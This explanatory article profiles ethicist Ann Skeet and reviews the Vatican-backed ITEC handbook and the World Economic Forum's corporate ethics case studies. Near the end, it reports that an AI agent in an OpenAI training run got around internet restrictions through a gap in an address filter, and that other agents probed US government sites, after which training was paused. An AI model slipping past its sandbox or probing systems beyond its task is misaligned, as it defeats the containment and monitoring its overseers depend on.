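# Ann Skeet on operational ethics for AI and the Vatican-backed ITEC roadmap

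## Ann Skeet and the institute set up with the Vatican

Ann Gregg Skeet leads the work on leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, part of Santa Clara University in California, and is the center's interim executive director. She writes and teaches about ethics in organisations, including how leaders shape a company's culture, what boards of directors should oversee, and how firms can build and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. Her work on AI includes *Ethics in the Age of Disruptive Technologies* (2023), a handbook for companies that she wrote with José Roger Flahaux and Brian Patrick Green. It was the first product of the Institute for Technology, Ethics, and Culture (ITEC), which the Markkula Center runs with a department of the Vatican. Skeet has also co-written work for the World Economic Forum on designing ethics into organisations and written about the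 2023 boardroom crisis at OpenAI.

When the handbook came out, Skeet told Gizmodo (*The Vatican Releases Its Own AI Ethics Handbook*, 2023) that companies' published principles already agreed on matters such as accountability and transparency, but that there was "less consensus about what to actually do". Her answer is operational ethics, which means turning ethical principles into what the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *ITEC Primer* calls "consistent, repeatable actions". An organisation does this by assigning owners and setting up procedures, training, reviews and measures. A company that has promised to respect privacy, for example, would also decide who is responsible for keeping that promise, what engineers must check before a release, and how managers will find out if the checks fail.

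### A career in management

Skeet worked in business before she moved into ethics. She studied economics at Bucknell University and earned an MBA at Harvard Business School. According to her profile at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, she spent her early career at C&P Telephone, now Verizon, in "outside plant", the cables, poles and ducts that connect an exchange to its customers. She was an executive at the newspaper group Knight Ridder for a decade, and her work there included serving as vice president of marketing for the San Jose Mercury News and Contra Costa Newspapers. She was also chief executive of American Leadership Forum Silicon Valley for eight years and president of Notre Dame High School, a Catholic school in San Jose. She has sat on several nonprofit boards and chaired two, and she had experience of board work before she wrote about it.

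Skeet teaches ethics literacy and technology governance to company directors at the Markkula Center. She also sits on the Enterprise AI Steering Committee of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies together with researchers and civil society groups, and on the advisory board of a center for technology and human dignity at Benedictine College. She belongs to the AI Research Group at the Dicastery for Culture and Education, a department of the Holy See's central administration that supports ITEC. She therefore takes part in the Vatican's work on AI, and the Vatican has also helped her as an author.

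Skeet is interim director of the whole Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, including ITEC. According to the center's *Press & Media Hub*, she succeeded Don Heider, who had led it for eight years. In October 2025, Santa Clara University published a job advertisement, *Executive Director, Markkula Center for Applied Ethics*, for a permanent director to start in summer 2026. The center still listed Skeet as interim director in November 2026. Companies that want to work with ITEC write to her.

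The center dates from 1986, when Linda and A.C. "Mike" Markkula Jr. gave a seed grant and an initial endowment. Santa Clara is a Jesuit university that requires every undergraduate to take an ethics course, and the center works across medicine, business, government, journalism and technology. Green, DeCosse and colleagues (2020) called it "the largest and most comprehensive one of its kind in the world" in *A University Applied Ethics Center*, but all seven authors, including Skeet, were writing about their own institution. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *About the Center*, it has worked with Salesforce, IBM and Microsoft on ethical standards, and representatives of major Silicon Valley companies and law firms sit on its advisory board. These close ties to the industry it advises give its staff a view of how companies work that few ethicists have, but they also give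 the center reasons to stay on good terms with those companies.

### How ITEC began

The idea came from Father Brendan McGuire, who ran the Personal Computer Memory Card International Association in the early 1990s. He became a priest in 2000 and is now pastor of a parish in Los Altos, in Silicon Valley. He kept in touch with friends from the computer industry, many of whom had become its leaders. In an interview for VOA's *New Handbook Highlights Ways to Develop Tech Ethically* (2023), McGuire said that their conversations had grown more serious about ten years earlier. His friends found what was coming in AI amazing and frightening, and they complained that "there's no mechanism to make decisions".

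McGuire went to Kirk Hanson, who then headed the Markkula Center, and to a local bishop to discuss what they could do. The companies were global, and McGuire did not expect them to pay much attention to a pastor or a local bishop, but somebody from the Vatican might do better. That led to an introduction to Bishop Paul Tighe, a senior official in the Vatican's department for culture, whom Pope Francis had asked to look further into the ethics of digital technology.

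Several years of informal work followed. In 2019 the Vatican held a conference in Rome called "The Common Good in the Digital Age", which by McGuire's count drew about 270 people, including Silicon Valley chief executives and specialists in robotics, cyberwarfare and security. After the conference, the ITEC team interviewed technology leaders and decided to write a practical guide. The phrase "common good" reappears in the handbook as the one commitment from which all its other principles follow. Most of this history comes from McGuire's own recollection. Tighe's shorter account is consistent with it. In the launch announcement by the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics (2023), he traced the project to meetings between the Vatican and the technology world, and said that the people he had met in Silicon Valley wanted to keep high ethical standards.

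Sources give two founding dates for ITEC. VOA reported that the Markkula Center and the Vatican officially created it in 2019, and Catholic Review gives the same year, with McGuire as co-founder. The Markkula Center, however, "announced the formation" of the institute on 28 June 2023, the day it released the handbook. The partners probably began working together under an agreement in 2019 and presented the institute to the public only when they had something to publish. VOA's report that the handbook had been in preparation for a few years supports this. The usual account cannot be literally right in one detail, because the Dicastery for Culture and Education did not exist in 2019. Pope Francis created it in 2022 by merging two older bodies, one of which was the Pontifical Council for Culture, where Tighe was secretary.

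### What "Vatican-backed" means

ITEC is "Vatican-backed" in the sense that one of the Holy See's sixteen dicasteries lends it support, contacts and a name, while a Californian university houses the institute and publishes its work. The dicastery took part in the project through its Centre for Digital Culture. In 2023 the Markkula Center described ITEC as its own initiative, "developed with support from" the dicastery. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Institute for Technology, Ethics, and Culture (ITEC)* now describes it as "a collaboration" between the center and the dicastery. The newer wording puts the partners on a more equal footing, but the institute is still based at the university.

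McGuire told Gizmodo that the plan was to use "the Vatican's convening power" to bring together executives from around the world. Companies that follow the handbook don't get a seal of approval, because the Markkula Center doesn't issue any.

The handbook's credits show the same division of labour. Flahaux, Green and Skeet researched and wrote it. Tighe contributed an introductory note, as Catholic News Agency (2023) reported. Flahaux is a retired operations executive who worked for SanDisk and other hardware companies and teaches engineering management at San José State University. Green directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center and holds a doctorate in ethics and social theory. The Markkula Center, ITEC and Santa Clara University published the book, and the authors and the center hold the copyright.

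ITEC thanks two private donors, Charmaine and Dan Warmenhoven, and the Lucas Brothers Foundation for making the institute and the handbook possible. It also thanks a group of organisations for "support from and collaboration with" them, which could mean money, staff time or advice, and it gives no sums. So publicly, the Vatican is a partner that vouches for the project, but ITEC's acknowledgements don't show whether it also gave money.

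Much of the press told a simpler story. Gizmodo wrote in its headline that the Vatican was releasing "its own" handbook, and in its opening lines described the contents as the ethics of AI "as defined by the Pope". GadgetMatch, a consumer technology site, used the headline *The Vatican Wrote a Handbook on AI Ethics*. The Longview News-Journal, a Texas newspaper, reported that Pope Francis and the Markkula Center had devised the guidelines together, under the headline *Pope Francis Publishes Artificial Intelligence Guidelines*, and the Indian outlet Firstpost used *PopeGPT*. Catholic News Agency more carefully described a handbook launched with the collaboration of the Vatican's culture and education body. The Markkula Center reposted the bolder stories on its website under their original headlines, which probably didn't help readers tell the difference.

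The mistake leads readers to expect the wrong sort of document. A papal text on AI would claim authority over Catholics and argue from doctrine. Skeet said that she and her co-authors had tried "to write in the language of business and engineers", and McGuire stressed that the guidelines were not only for Catholics, so any authority the handbook has must come from its usefulness to managers.

Church teaching on AI is separate from the handbook and has grown quickly since the handbook appeared. In January 2025 the Dicastery for Culture and Education and the Vatican's doctrinal office jointly issued "Antiqua et nova", a note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence. Pope Leo XIV then devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, to AI. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, and the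 Vatican released it ten days later, as reported in Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026). Leo wants to "disarm AI", by which he means freeing it from military and commercial rivalry, and he asks for stricter national and international regulation of AI companies, according to Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026). He comes close to the handbook in a passage quoted in Catholic News Herald's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), where he writes that "we cannot consider AI to be morally neutral" and that ethics must examine how engineers design a system as well as how people use it. But Leo addresses governments and whole societies, while Skeet and her co-authors address the people who run a company. McGuire sees no conflict between the two approaches. He told Gizmodo in 2023 that "major guardrails are absolutely necessary" and that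 governments would bring them in eventually; the handbook was for companies willing to move sooner.

### The survey and later work

ITEC's main publication after the handbook was an opinion poll. ITEC and the Markkula Center commissioned a survey of 3,000 American adults, which Pollfish ran online on 7 November 2023, ten days before OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics published the results on 13 December as *Ethics in the Age of AI* (2023). Of the respondents, 86% wanted regulation of the companies developing AI, and 70% thought the companies should pause to consider the effects on society. Some 55% believed the companies were not considering ethics as they designed the technology, and 51% had little or no trust in them.

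These numbers deserve some caution. The stated margin of error, plus or minus two percentage points, fits a random sample of 3,000, but Pollfish recruits people who use mobile apps and agree to answer questions. Several questions offered only yes or no, and few people will say they don't care whether AI is ethical (82% said they did care). Wording also affected the answers. When asked how concerned they were that AI would harm the human race, 68% said "very" or "somewhat". But when the same people could choose between excitement and concern about AI's future, 45% chose excitement and 35% chose concern, and 55% expected AI to help society overall. The poll is decent evidence that Americans distrusted AI companies and favoured rules for them, but weaker evidence of widespread dread.

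In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics announcement, Skeet suggested that distrust of the companies might explain the demand for regulation, and she urged leaders to win trust by building ethics into their AI systems and corporate cultures. The pollsters did not ask why people wanted regulation, so her explanation is conjecture. They also did not ask whether better conduct inside companies would satisfy respondents. Skeet told TechTarget, in comments the center reproduced in *AI Companies Losing Public Trust in Safety*, that damage to a company's reputation can become "a loss of shareholder value".

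ITEC has been quieter since. In October 2026 its website had the handbook, the shorter Primer, an overview of the handbook's stages, its list of principles and the 2023 survey, but no second survey or new edition of the handbook. Its news items were commentary. Green had spoken to Catholic news outlets, and he and Agbonkhianmeghe Orobator, dean of Santa Clara's Jesuit School of Theology, had written for Religion News Service. Under his own name, McGuire has written a book, *The Soul of AI*, and an article praising the AI company Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon, both listed in the National Catholic Reporter's *Brendan McGuire*. He told Catholic Review that he found Leo's call for a "disarmament of the algorithms" powerful, and compared the race between AI developers to the nuclear arms race.

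Skeet has also written recently on subjects other than AI, including the verdicts against Meta and Google over social media, which she regards as a failure of leadership, and Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's 2026 speech at Davos. The Markkula Center also offers company directors a webinar on ethical culture. Its premise is that a board's duty to oversee risk now includes culture, and that growth pressure and AI-driven decisions make this duty harder to carry out.

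## Ethics as a matter of company design: the World Economic Forum studies

Skeet's interest in company culture rests on a claim from social psychology that the setting people work in shapes their conduct more than most of us suppose, and that hiring decent people therefore won't by itself make a company behave well. She helped make this case in *Ethics by Design* (2020), a white paper that the World Economic Forum, which brings together business and government leaders, produced with the consulting firm Deloitte and the Markkula Center. The Forum and the center wanted to close what they call the intention-action gap between people's ethical aims and what their organisation does. Case studies of Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce followed.

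Skeet was one of the white paper's seven lead contributors. Four of the others came from Deloitte, and Daniel Lim was on loan to the Forum from Salesforce, one of the companies the paper presents as a good example. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Collaboration with the World Economic Forum and Deloitte Encourages Ethical Use* calls Skeet a major contributor and credits the underlying theory to two behavioural scientists, Nicholas Epley and David Tannenbaum.

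### Why good intentions fail at work

The argument begins with people's tendency to give too much weight to personality and too little to circumstances when they explain someone's behaviour. The white paper's example is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 65% of participants followed instructions to give another person what they believed was the most severe electric shock possible, though none had predicted that they would. People also overlook the ethical side of a decision when their attention is elsewhere, and they often reason about right and wrong only afterwards, to justify what they have done. If this is correct, ethics courses and hunts for "bad apples" will achieve little unless the workplace changes too.

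The authors say that situations drive behaviour more than people intuitively expect. They don't show that situations matter more than character, and neither does Milgram's result, since about a third of his participants refused to go on despite being in the same room and under the same orders as the rest.

Some of the research behind this argument has held up better than the rest. Jerry Burger partly repeated Milgram's experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and found that 70% of participants were ready to continue, somewhat fewer than in the original. Later work in Milgram's archives showed that many of his participants had doubted the shocks were real. The field's best-known retraction came in 2021, when the journal PNAS withdrew a 2012 paper on whether people report more honestly when they sign a form at the top. Outside researchers had found signs of fabricated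 data. Francesca Gino, Max Bazerman and Dan Ariely were among the paper's co-authors; Gino and Ariely have denied falsifying data. The white paper, *Ethics by Design*, draws on other work by all three but does not use the signing experiment in its argument.

The size of the effects is a bigger worry for a company that wants to copy these methods. According to the white paper, pop-up reminders to people claiming unemployment insurance in New Mexico cut overpayments by 35%. But Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) found that the average effect of such "nudges" was 8.7 percentage points in published trials and only 1.4 in the full record of two American nudge units, so managers should probably expect modest results.

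### Attention, construal and motivation

Epley and Tannenbaum proposed three levers for designing a workplace. One of them, attention, is having the ethical question in mind when making a decision. For example, the British telecoms group BT built its human rights assessment into the checks its staff make before a sale, so that the issue comes up while they can still change or refuse the deal. The authors warn that checklists can turn into box-ticking if a company does nothing else.

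Construal is how people interpret the situation they are in. In one experiment, students cooperated less in a game when researchers called it the "Wall Street Game" than when they called it the "Community Game". A workplace example is Duplex, an AI system Google demonstrated in 2018 that booked appointments by telephone in a convincingly human voice, complete with "ummm". Developers cheered, but critics objected that the system deceived the people it called. Google then clarified that Duplex would identify itself. According to the World Economic Forum study, viewing the product in ethical terms during development might have prevented the outcry.

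Motivation covers people's reasons for acting on what they notice. Many people want to behave well, and the paper cites research showing that cash rewards can weaken that wish. It favors shared norms and visible examples set by leaders instead. After someone poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, Johnson & Johnson quickly recalled the product, which showed employees that its chief executive put public safety before profit.

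Skeet's own ideas are clearest in this third lever. The paper develops it using her 2019 account of a healthy organisational culture, in which people build relationships across the company, departments work together on strategy and daily operations, and the organisation regularly examines itself. The tools include job rotation, cross-departmental teams and self-assessments.

### What thirteen companies reported

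The team interviewed executives at 13 companies in the late summer of 2020. Seven of the companies were in the Fortune 500, and the executives worked in seven countries. The paper does not give the number of people interviewed.

It reports eight findings. Companies do best when they use all three levers together. Construal is the hardest, and some firms had invested heavily in a framework for ethical decisions and then struggled to make it useful. Ethics had become a business function with its own job titles, and ethical reviews of products were becoming standard. Employees looked to senior leaders for guidance, while customers increasingly expected ethical conduct. Companies grew more skilled at moral reasoning as they matured. The paper also calls diversity fundamental and acknowledges that its own interviewees were not diverse on several dimensions.

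Their ten recommendations turn these findings into tasks for managers:

- Invest in all three levers, and assess whether employees act on the company's values or only to get what they want and avoid trouble.
- Examine the company's culture regularly, and check that it accepts responsibility to society and trusts employees to make moral judgments.
- Involve the people a decision affects, consider its later effects and explain the reasons publicly.
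- Write a rubric for ethical decisions that fits the company's mission, and train any central ethics body to use it.
- Use difficult moments to introduce ethics, and record the lessons.
- Build ethics into hiring, orientation, training and evaluation.

This is sensible advice, but the interviews can't establish that it works. The paper reports confirming its hypothesis about combining the levers, but it does so by sorting well-known failures, such as Boeing's 737 MAX, under missing levers and executives' success stories under levers in use. Almost any case would fit one of these two groups. Amazon appears in both. Its sale of facial recognition software to government agencies counts as a failure of construal and motivation, and its later decision to stop selling to the police counts as a project given up "because of ethics", although the paper reports that a public outcry came first. The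 paper also praises the AI company DataRobot for tracking how often the media mention it in connection with ethics, which measures publicity.

The World Economic Forum's web page for the paper goes further, describing its steps as "proven to be more effective" than compliance training and financial compensation. Some of the experiments the paper cites compare different incentives, but nobody had tested the ten recommendations against ordinary compliance training.

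*5 Traits of Organizations that use Tech Responsibly* (Skeet and Lim, 2020), written with a Deloitte co-author, condenses the work into an article for executives. The traits are technical knowledge, social responsibility, a foundation of trust, ethical deliberation and leadership commitment. Technical knowledge is the most useful addition, because a committee that doesn't understand what a system does can't judge its risks. The list is partly circular, though, because deliberating about ethics is one of the traits that identify ethical organisations. The article also says that such companies are building stronger businesses, but the white paper supports this with executives' opinions and no financial comparison.

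### Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce

The first case study, from February 2021, traced Microsoft's efforts back to 2016, when pranksters taught its chatbot Tay to make racist and misogynistic remarks and the company withdrew it within 24 hours. The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021) explains that Microsoft adopted principles for responsible AI in 2018 and then built a structure to carry them out. The Aether committee gives scientific and engineering advice, the Office of Responsible AI handles policy and sensitive uses, and the RAISE group helps engineers apply the rules. "Responsible AI Champs" throughout the company advise their colleagues. Product teams can use software that looks for unfair results, a role-playing game about possible harms, or a "community jury" of people whom a product would affect. One product group also wrote responsible-AI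 goals into its employees' performance reviews, which gave managers there a reason to ask about them.

The researchers checked Microsoft against best practices the Markkula Center had published in 2018 and found that the company had implemented or begun most of them. This comparison measured how closely Microsoft's procedures matched the center's advice, but not whether its products did less harm. The researchers also pointed to consent and privacy features in several products and suggested that these might have been weaker without the new procedures. That is plausible, but they had no comparable product built without the procedures.

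The study of IBM, published that September, begins with Francesca Rossi, who joined the company in 2015 to work on AI ethics and gathered 40 colleagues to explore the subject. IBM then set up an AI ethics board, which Rossi led with the chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery. *Ethics by Design* reports that the first board raised awareness but had too little power and too few senior executives, so IBM restructured it and gave it more authority over training, development and proposed products. Because one board can't supervise more than 345,000 employees, "focal points" in the business units officially handle ethical questions, and a network of volunteers promotes AI ethics elsewhere in the company. The World Economic Forum's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (2021) also describes five free toolkits, including one with 70 measures of fairness and 10 methods for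 reducing bias.

The evidence for both studies came largely from the companies. The Forum's team had interviewed Microsoft and IBM executives for *Ethics by Design* in September 2020. Its summaries of the two case studies describe internal structures, tools and milestones but do not quote any customers, former employees or critics.

The World Economic Forum's Salesforce study, *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), describes its method more openly, which involved working with Salesforce employees and examining the company's ethics materials. Two of the four lead authors were Salesforce employees, and one of them, Christina Zhang, also praises her team's "amazing period" of growth in the text. Salesforce had funded two employees on loan to lead the wider Forum project.

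The study still gives useful detail about how Salesforce handles ethical concerns. In June 2018 Salesforce employees wrote to the chief executive, Marc Benioff, asking him to re-examine a contract with US Customs and Border Protection while the government was separating migrant families. Benioff responded by announcing an Office of Ethical and Humane Use. The office takes concerns from staff, researches them and brings them to an advisory council of executives, front-line employees and outside experts. The company pays the front-line employees and outsiders for their time. The co-chief executives made the final decisions. This process led to a rule against using Salesforce's platform to sell assault weapons online. The company also publishes "model cards", which explain how an AI model works and where it may go wrong, and managers can write ethics tasks into their teams' goals.

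Most of the numbers in the study measure activity, such as the 4,900 new hires who attended an ethics session over two years and the 14,000 employees who received a newsletter. The study doesn't report how often the office stopped or changed a product, or what Salesforce did about the border contract that prompted the original complaint.

Skeet's part in the case studies is smaller than her part in *Ethics by Design*. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Modeling Responsible Technology* credits her, Don Heider and Brian Green with contributing to the Microsoft and IBM studies, but doesn't specify who did what. When the IBM study came out, the center's *Ethics Center, WEF Help Firms Operationalize Ethics in Technology* (2021) named only Green and Heider. The Salesforce study lists Green as a lead author and doesn't list Skeet among its authors or in its acknowledgements.

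### Sharing practices or grading companies

All three companies cooperated, and the series has no comparison group. A firm with an impressive ethics board and a poor record would have had little reason to volunteer, so readers can't tell whether the structures improve conduct or are just more common at companies with money and a reputation to protect.

In fairness, the studies were meant to share practices, and the Salesforce study says it does not present the companies as "unreachable paragons of virtue", since each had stumbled first. A manager setting up an advisory council can learn from Salesforce's decision to pay its council members, whether or not anyone has measured the council's effect. The Forum's article on IBM says that ways to measure success and failure might come "over time".

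Others, including the Markkula Center, wrongly treated the studies as verdicts on the companies. The center's announcement of the IBM study described a "clear and proven pathway" to responsible technology. IBM told readers of a corporate report that the Forum and the center had "recognized IBM as an AI ethics leader". The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Lab's *Recommended Reading* called the study "independent", though the lab is itself one of IBM's partnerships. *Responsible Use of Technology*, Ganapini's (2021) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, was also favorable, and disclosed that Ganapini was working with Rossi's team at IBM. But it also called for independent oversight and audits, which the studies do not.

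### What became of the structures

*Ethics by Design* had singled out Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, a group inside engineering, as one decision that activated all three levers. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated the team during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The team had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 had already cut it to about seven by moving most of them elsewhere. According to Platformer, the executive John Montgomery told staff at the time of the reorganisation that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. *Ethics by Design* thanks Montgomery for his help and names him among the leaders who credited Microsoft's culture for its ethics programmes.

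This episode supports the theory more than the advice. Commercial pressure is part of the setting people work in, and here it outweighed a structure meant to change that setting. The white paper had acknowledged in a note that a company's financial obligations may limit what its ethics staff can do, but none of its recommendations protects an ethics team from the executives above it.

Microsoft's central structures lasted longer. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, co-signed the foreword to the company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* covers misuse and the control of AI agents, and includes case studies of Microsoft's own systems. *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a Microsoft training guide, still describes the Champs as the link between employees and the central teams. These publications show that Microsoft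 has kept its procedures and that it reports on them, though it chooses what to include.

IBM has kept a similar arrangement, which it describes as a board supervised by senior leaders, with focal points and a volunteer network. IBM's *Responsible Use of AI for Social Impact* (2026), a guide for nonprofits, refers to a "Responsible Technology Board", probably the ethics board under a broader name. The guide also promotes IBM's products for governing AI, so the company now sells tools for some of the practices the case study praised.

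Salesforce published a report on trusted AI and agents in 2025. That October, The New York Times reported that the company had pitched its AI to Immigration and Customs Enforcement as a way to recruit thousands of new officers quickly. Employees had written to Benioff in 2018 over a contract with the border agency, which belongs to the same government department.

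## The ITEC handbook: from principles to company procedures

The World Economic Forum studies described what three large companies had built. The ITEC handbook explains how any company could build something similar, in what order, and who should be in charge of each part. Flahaux and colleagues begin with the same intention-action gap that interested the Forum. They give five reasons why efforts at technology ethics fail:

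1. The company overlooks some stakeholders, meaning people or organisations that affect a product or feel its effects. Many of them never use the product.
2. Too few of its leaders are committed. They may answer employees' worries with symbolic gestures and underfunded projects, and then put a quick launch first.
3. The leaders are committed, but the company lacks the skills, knowledge or money to act.
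4. It assesses risks incompletely. It might set up an ethics committee, for example, and never check whether the products improved afterwards.
5. It slips back into old habits, especially when business is bad or a new chief executive has other priorities.

The authors cite no study to support this list. The only failure they name is Boeing's 737 MAX, which they blame on an ethical culture that declined after changes of leadership. Still, the list fits what happened to Microsoft's Ethics and Society team.

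The handbook is weaker on conflicts between ethics and profit. It acknowledges that most American companies work under rules that put shareholders first, but argues that ethical conduct protects a company's value in the long run. That is often true, but a company can also profit for years from a harmful product, and a manager who wants to withdraw it will find little in the handbook to persuade a board happy with the profits.

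### Four layers of principles

The handbook's principles run from the very general to the very specific. At the top is a single anchoring principle: "Our actions are for the Common Good of Humanity and the Environment". Seven guiding principles explain what that means:

1. Respect for human dignity and rights, including privacy, safety and the right to an explanation.
2. Promote human well-being, from safe working conditions to users' emotional health.
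3. Invest in humanity, for instance by building sound institutions and thinking about the long term.
4. Promote justice, access, diversity, equity and inclusion, which includes designing products for all types of people.
5. Recognize that Earth is for all life, a principle that covers climate change and biodiversity.
6. Maintain accountability, for companies, governments and users as well as individual employees.
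7. Promote transparency and explainability, including human oversight of machines.

In *Bridging the Gap between the Theory of Ethical Principles and the Practice*, the short version also known as the ITEC Primer, Flahaux, Green and Skeet shorten the fourth principle to "Promote Justice and Access" without explaining why.

The layer below these has 46 specifying principles, each a sentence or a short paragraph. The lowest layer has no fixed number of principles. It consists of action principles, which tell employees what to do in a particular situation. *ITEC Principles and How to Use Them* (Flahaux, Green and Skeet, 2023) gives nine samples, attached to eight of the 46 specifying principles. One commits a company to collecting no more data than it needs. Another commits it to storing data securely, with the example "in W case, X security measures should be taken". The authors use letters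 because they think only the people doing the work can fill in the details. That is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest writing to the company.

Companies can also change any of the layers, including the anchoring principle. This makes the scheme easier to adopt, but it also means a company could drop whichever principle it finds most burdensome and still say it uses the handbook.

### The roadmap

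The handbook's roadmap has five stages, and the fourth has two parts that run side by side. Its central document is the governance framework, a master plan of the rules, practices and processes that a company needs for responsible technology. The company then carries out this plan through a responsible technology management system, a set of working procedures for its culture and the life cycle of its products.

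| Stage | Owner | Main deliverables | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leadership decision | Chief executive, or a technology ethics champion with the chief executive's support | Anchoring principle, public policy statement, appointment of the champion | Win real commitment from the board and senior executives |
| 2. Baseline assessment | Champion | Reports on the company's ethical culture and on how it develops products | Find out what the company does now |
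| 3. Governance framework | Champion | The framework, including all four layers of principles | Decide what the company should do |
| 4a. Culture | Head of human resources | Training, job descriptions, rewards and measures, in working order | Prepare employees to notice and act on ethical problems |
| 4b. Product life cycle | Head of product and service development | Ethical requirements, design reviews and rules for users, in working order | Build ethics into products from first concept to end of life |
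| 5. Ongoing operations | Champion or chief operating officer | Yearly plan with targets, yearly report on the system | Keep the system going and improve it |

The champion has the most demanding job. Flahaux and colleagues want this person to be a senior executive who reports to the chief executive and answers to a board committee. In stage 2 the champion surveys and interviews employees, if necessary through an outside firm that can keep their answers anonymous. By stage 5 the company should hold monthly reviews of its operations, quarterly reviews by executives and a yearly review by the board.

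In *An Overview of the Five Stages of the ITEC Roadmap*, Flahaux, Green and Skeet (2023) compare all this to a journey on which stage 3 sets the destination. They don't expect every company to go through the stages in order. Ethics work often begins informally in the middle stages, and the company realises only afterwards that it has missed earlier or later ones. Companies that have already done some of the work can use the roadmap as a checklist.

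### An illustration: the refund chatbot

An imaginary retailer adopts a chatbot to answer customers and decide small refund claims. The handbook contains no such example, and the rule and numbers here are invented to show how the handbook's parts fit together.

The anchoring principle commits the retailer to the common good, which is too general to settle how it should handle refunds. Respect for human dignity and rights is more relevant, because one of its specifying principles is a "right to appeal to a human". Someone affected by an automated decision should be able to get an explanation from a person, but the handbook doesn't say that this person can change the decision. It also gives no sample action principle for this right, so the retailer writes its own: when the chatbot refuses a refund, the customer can ask for a member of staff, who will explain the refusal within one working day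 and can reverse it. The power to reverse a refusal goes further than the handbook, but a right to appeal means little without it.

In stage 1 the chief executive appoints a champion and the board approves the project. In stage 2 the champion interviews the support staff and learns that they can't see why the chatbot refused a claim. In stage 3 the champion writes the new rule into the governance framework and makes the head of customer support accountable for it. (The handbook calls for exactly one accountable person for each group of activities, however many people do the work.)

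Next, in stage 4a, the head of human resources trains support staff to explain refusals and updates their job descriptions to give them the authority to reverse refusals. In stage 4b, the head of product development updates the chatbot's specification to require that it record a reason for every refusal and show customers how to reach a person. Quality engineers test both features before the launch.

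In stage 5 the retailer measures what share of the customers who ask for a person get an answer within one working day. The target is 95%. If the result is 80%, the head of customer support has to explain the shortfall at the monthly review and say when it will end. But the retailer could reach its target by hiding the button, since hardly anyone would then ask. The authors recommend no more than two measures for each set of activities, so a sensible second one would be the share of refused customers who ask for a person. If almost none do, managers should check whether the button is easy to find.

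The handbook does this kind of work well. The retailer began with a promise about dignity and now has a rule, and its managers can tell whether the person responsible has followed that rule.

### When principles conflict

The chatbot also creates a conflict between principles. The retailer needs to keep records of conversations to check the refusals, but it has promised not to collect more data than necessary. It has to decide how long to keep the records and who may read them.

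Flahaux and colleagues don't rank the seven guiding principles. They acknowledge that privacy can conflict with both safety and transparency, and that autonomy can conflict with nearly everything, including itself. More detailed rules won't solve the problem, because the more specific the rules are, the more of them a company needs and the more often they conflict. A complete list would need a rule for every case anyone will ever face. They conclude that people must use their judgment, comparing this to a legal system, which has judges and juries as well as laws.

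They are right that no list could settle every case, and a fixed ranking would sometimes give terrible answers. But the comparison with courts also shows what is missing, since judges give reasons, the losing side can often appeal, and judges usually have no stake in the outcome, whereas a product manager with a launch date does. The handbook offers some help. It includes the Markkula Center's method for making ethical decisions, which asks people to consider a problem in terms of rights, justice, consequences, the common good, virtue and care, and then to imagine explaining their choice to someone they respect. It also recommends keeping a written record of the ethical work done during design for later reviewers to examine. A company that takes the comparison with courts seriously should record its reasons whenever one principle gives way to another, and let someone outside the product team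 review them.

When principles conflict, the ITEC handbook advises people to choose whatever best protects the common good. This advice is of limited help because people who disagree about privacy and safety usually disagree about the common good too.

### Speed, and OpenAI's pause

One of the sample action principles, "we will not develop products faster than we can consider their ethical impacts", is relevant to the race between AI developers. The principle also requires the company to be able to mitigate the problems it finds. The ITEC handbook suggests slowing down when a product would make money soon but harm society later.

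OpenAI did slow down in September 2026. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September an AI agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a system can look up. OpenAI stopped that run and later halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

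OpenAI's pause was roughly what the rule calls for, though there is no sign that the company had the handbook in mind. It gave up training time until it had dealt with a problem. But under the rule, companies should consider the effects of their work as they go, and OpenAI noticed this weakness only when a control failed. Its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

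It was also OpenAI's second halt to development in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company said it expected to "hit pause" again. A critic could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was developing models faster than it could understand them. OpenAI could reply that some faults appear only once a model is running, and that a rule requiring perfect foresight would forbid all development. The handbook can't settle this argument because it doesn't specify how much consideration is enough, what should trigger a halt or who may order one. OpenAI's conditions for restarting were more specific, although OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them.

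The handbook has little about keeping control of advanced AI. Its main statement on the subject is the specifying principle that people should oversee all machine systems, partly to keep them from "going astray and causing harm", but it has no sample action principle to go with this. The authors explain how a company should watch its users for misuse, as close to real time as possible, and how to respond to violations. They don't describe a similar procedure for an AI system that gets around its own restrictions, or discuss how to contain such a system or shut it down. But they were writing in early 2023, largely for companies that buy or adapt technology, and a retailer's chatbot needs fewer of these safeguards than an OpenAI training run. A company that develops advanced AI would have to look for them elsewhere.

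### Who can stop a company that skips a stage

Each stage of the roadmap has a checklist that a company should complete before moving on. But the people completing the checklists are largely reviewing their own work. In stage 2, for example, the champion is responsible for both the stage and six of the ten items on its checklist.

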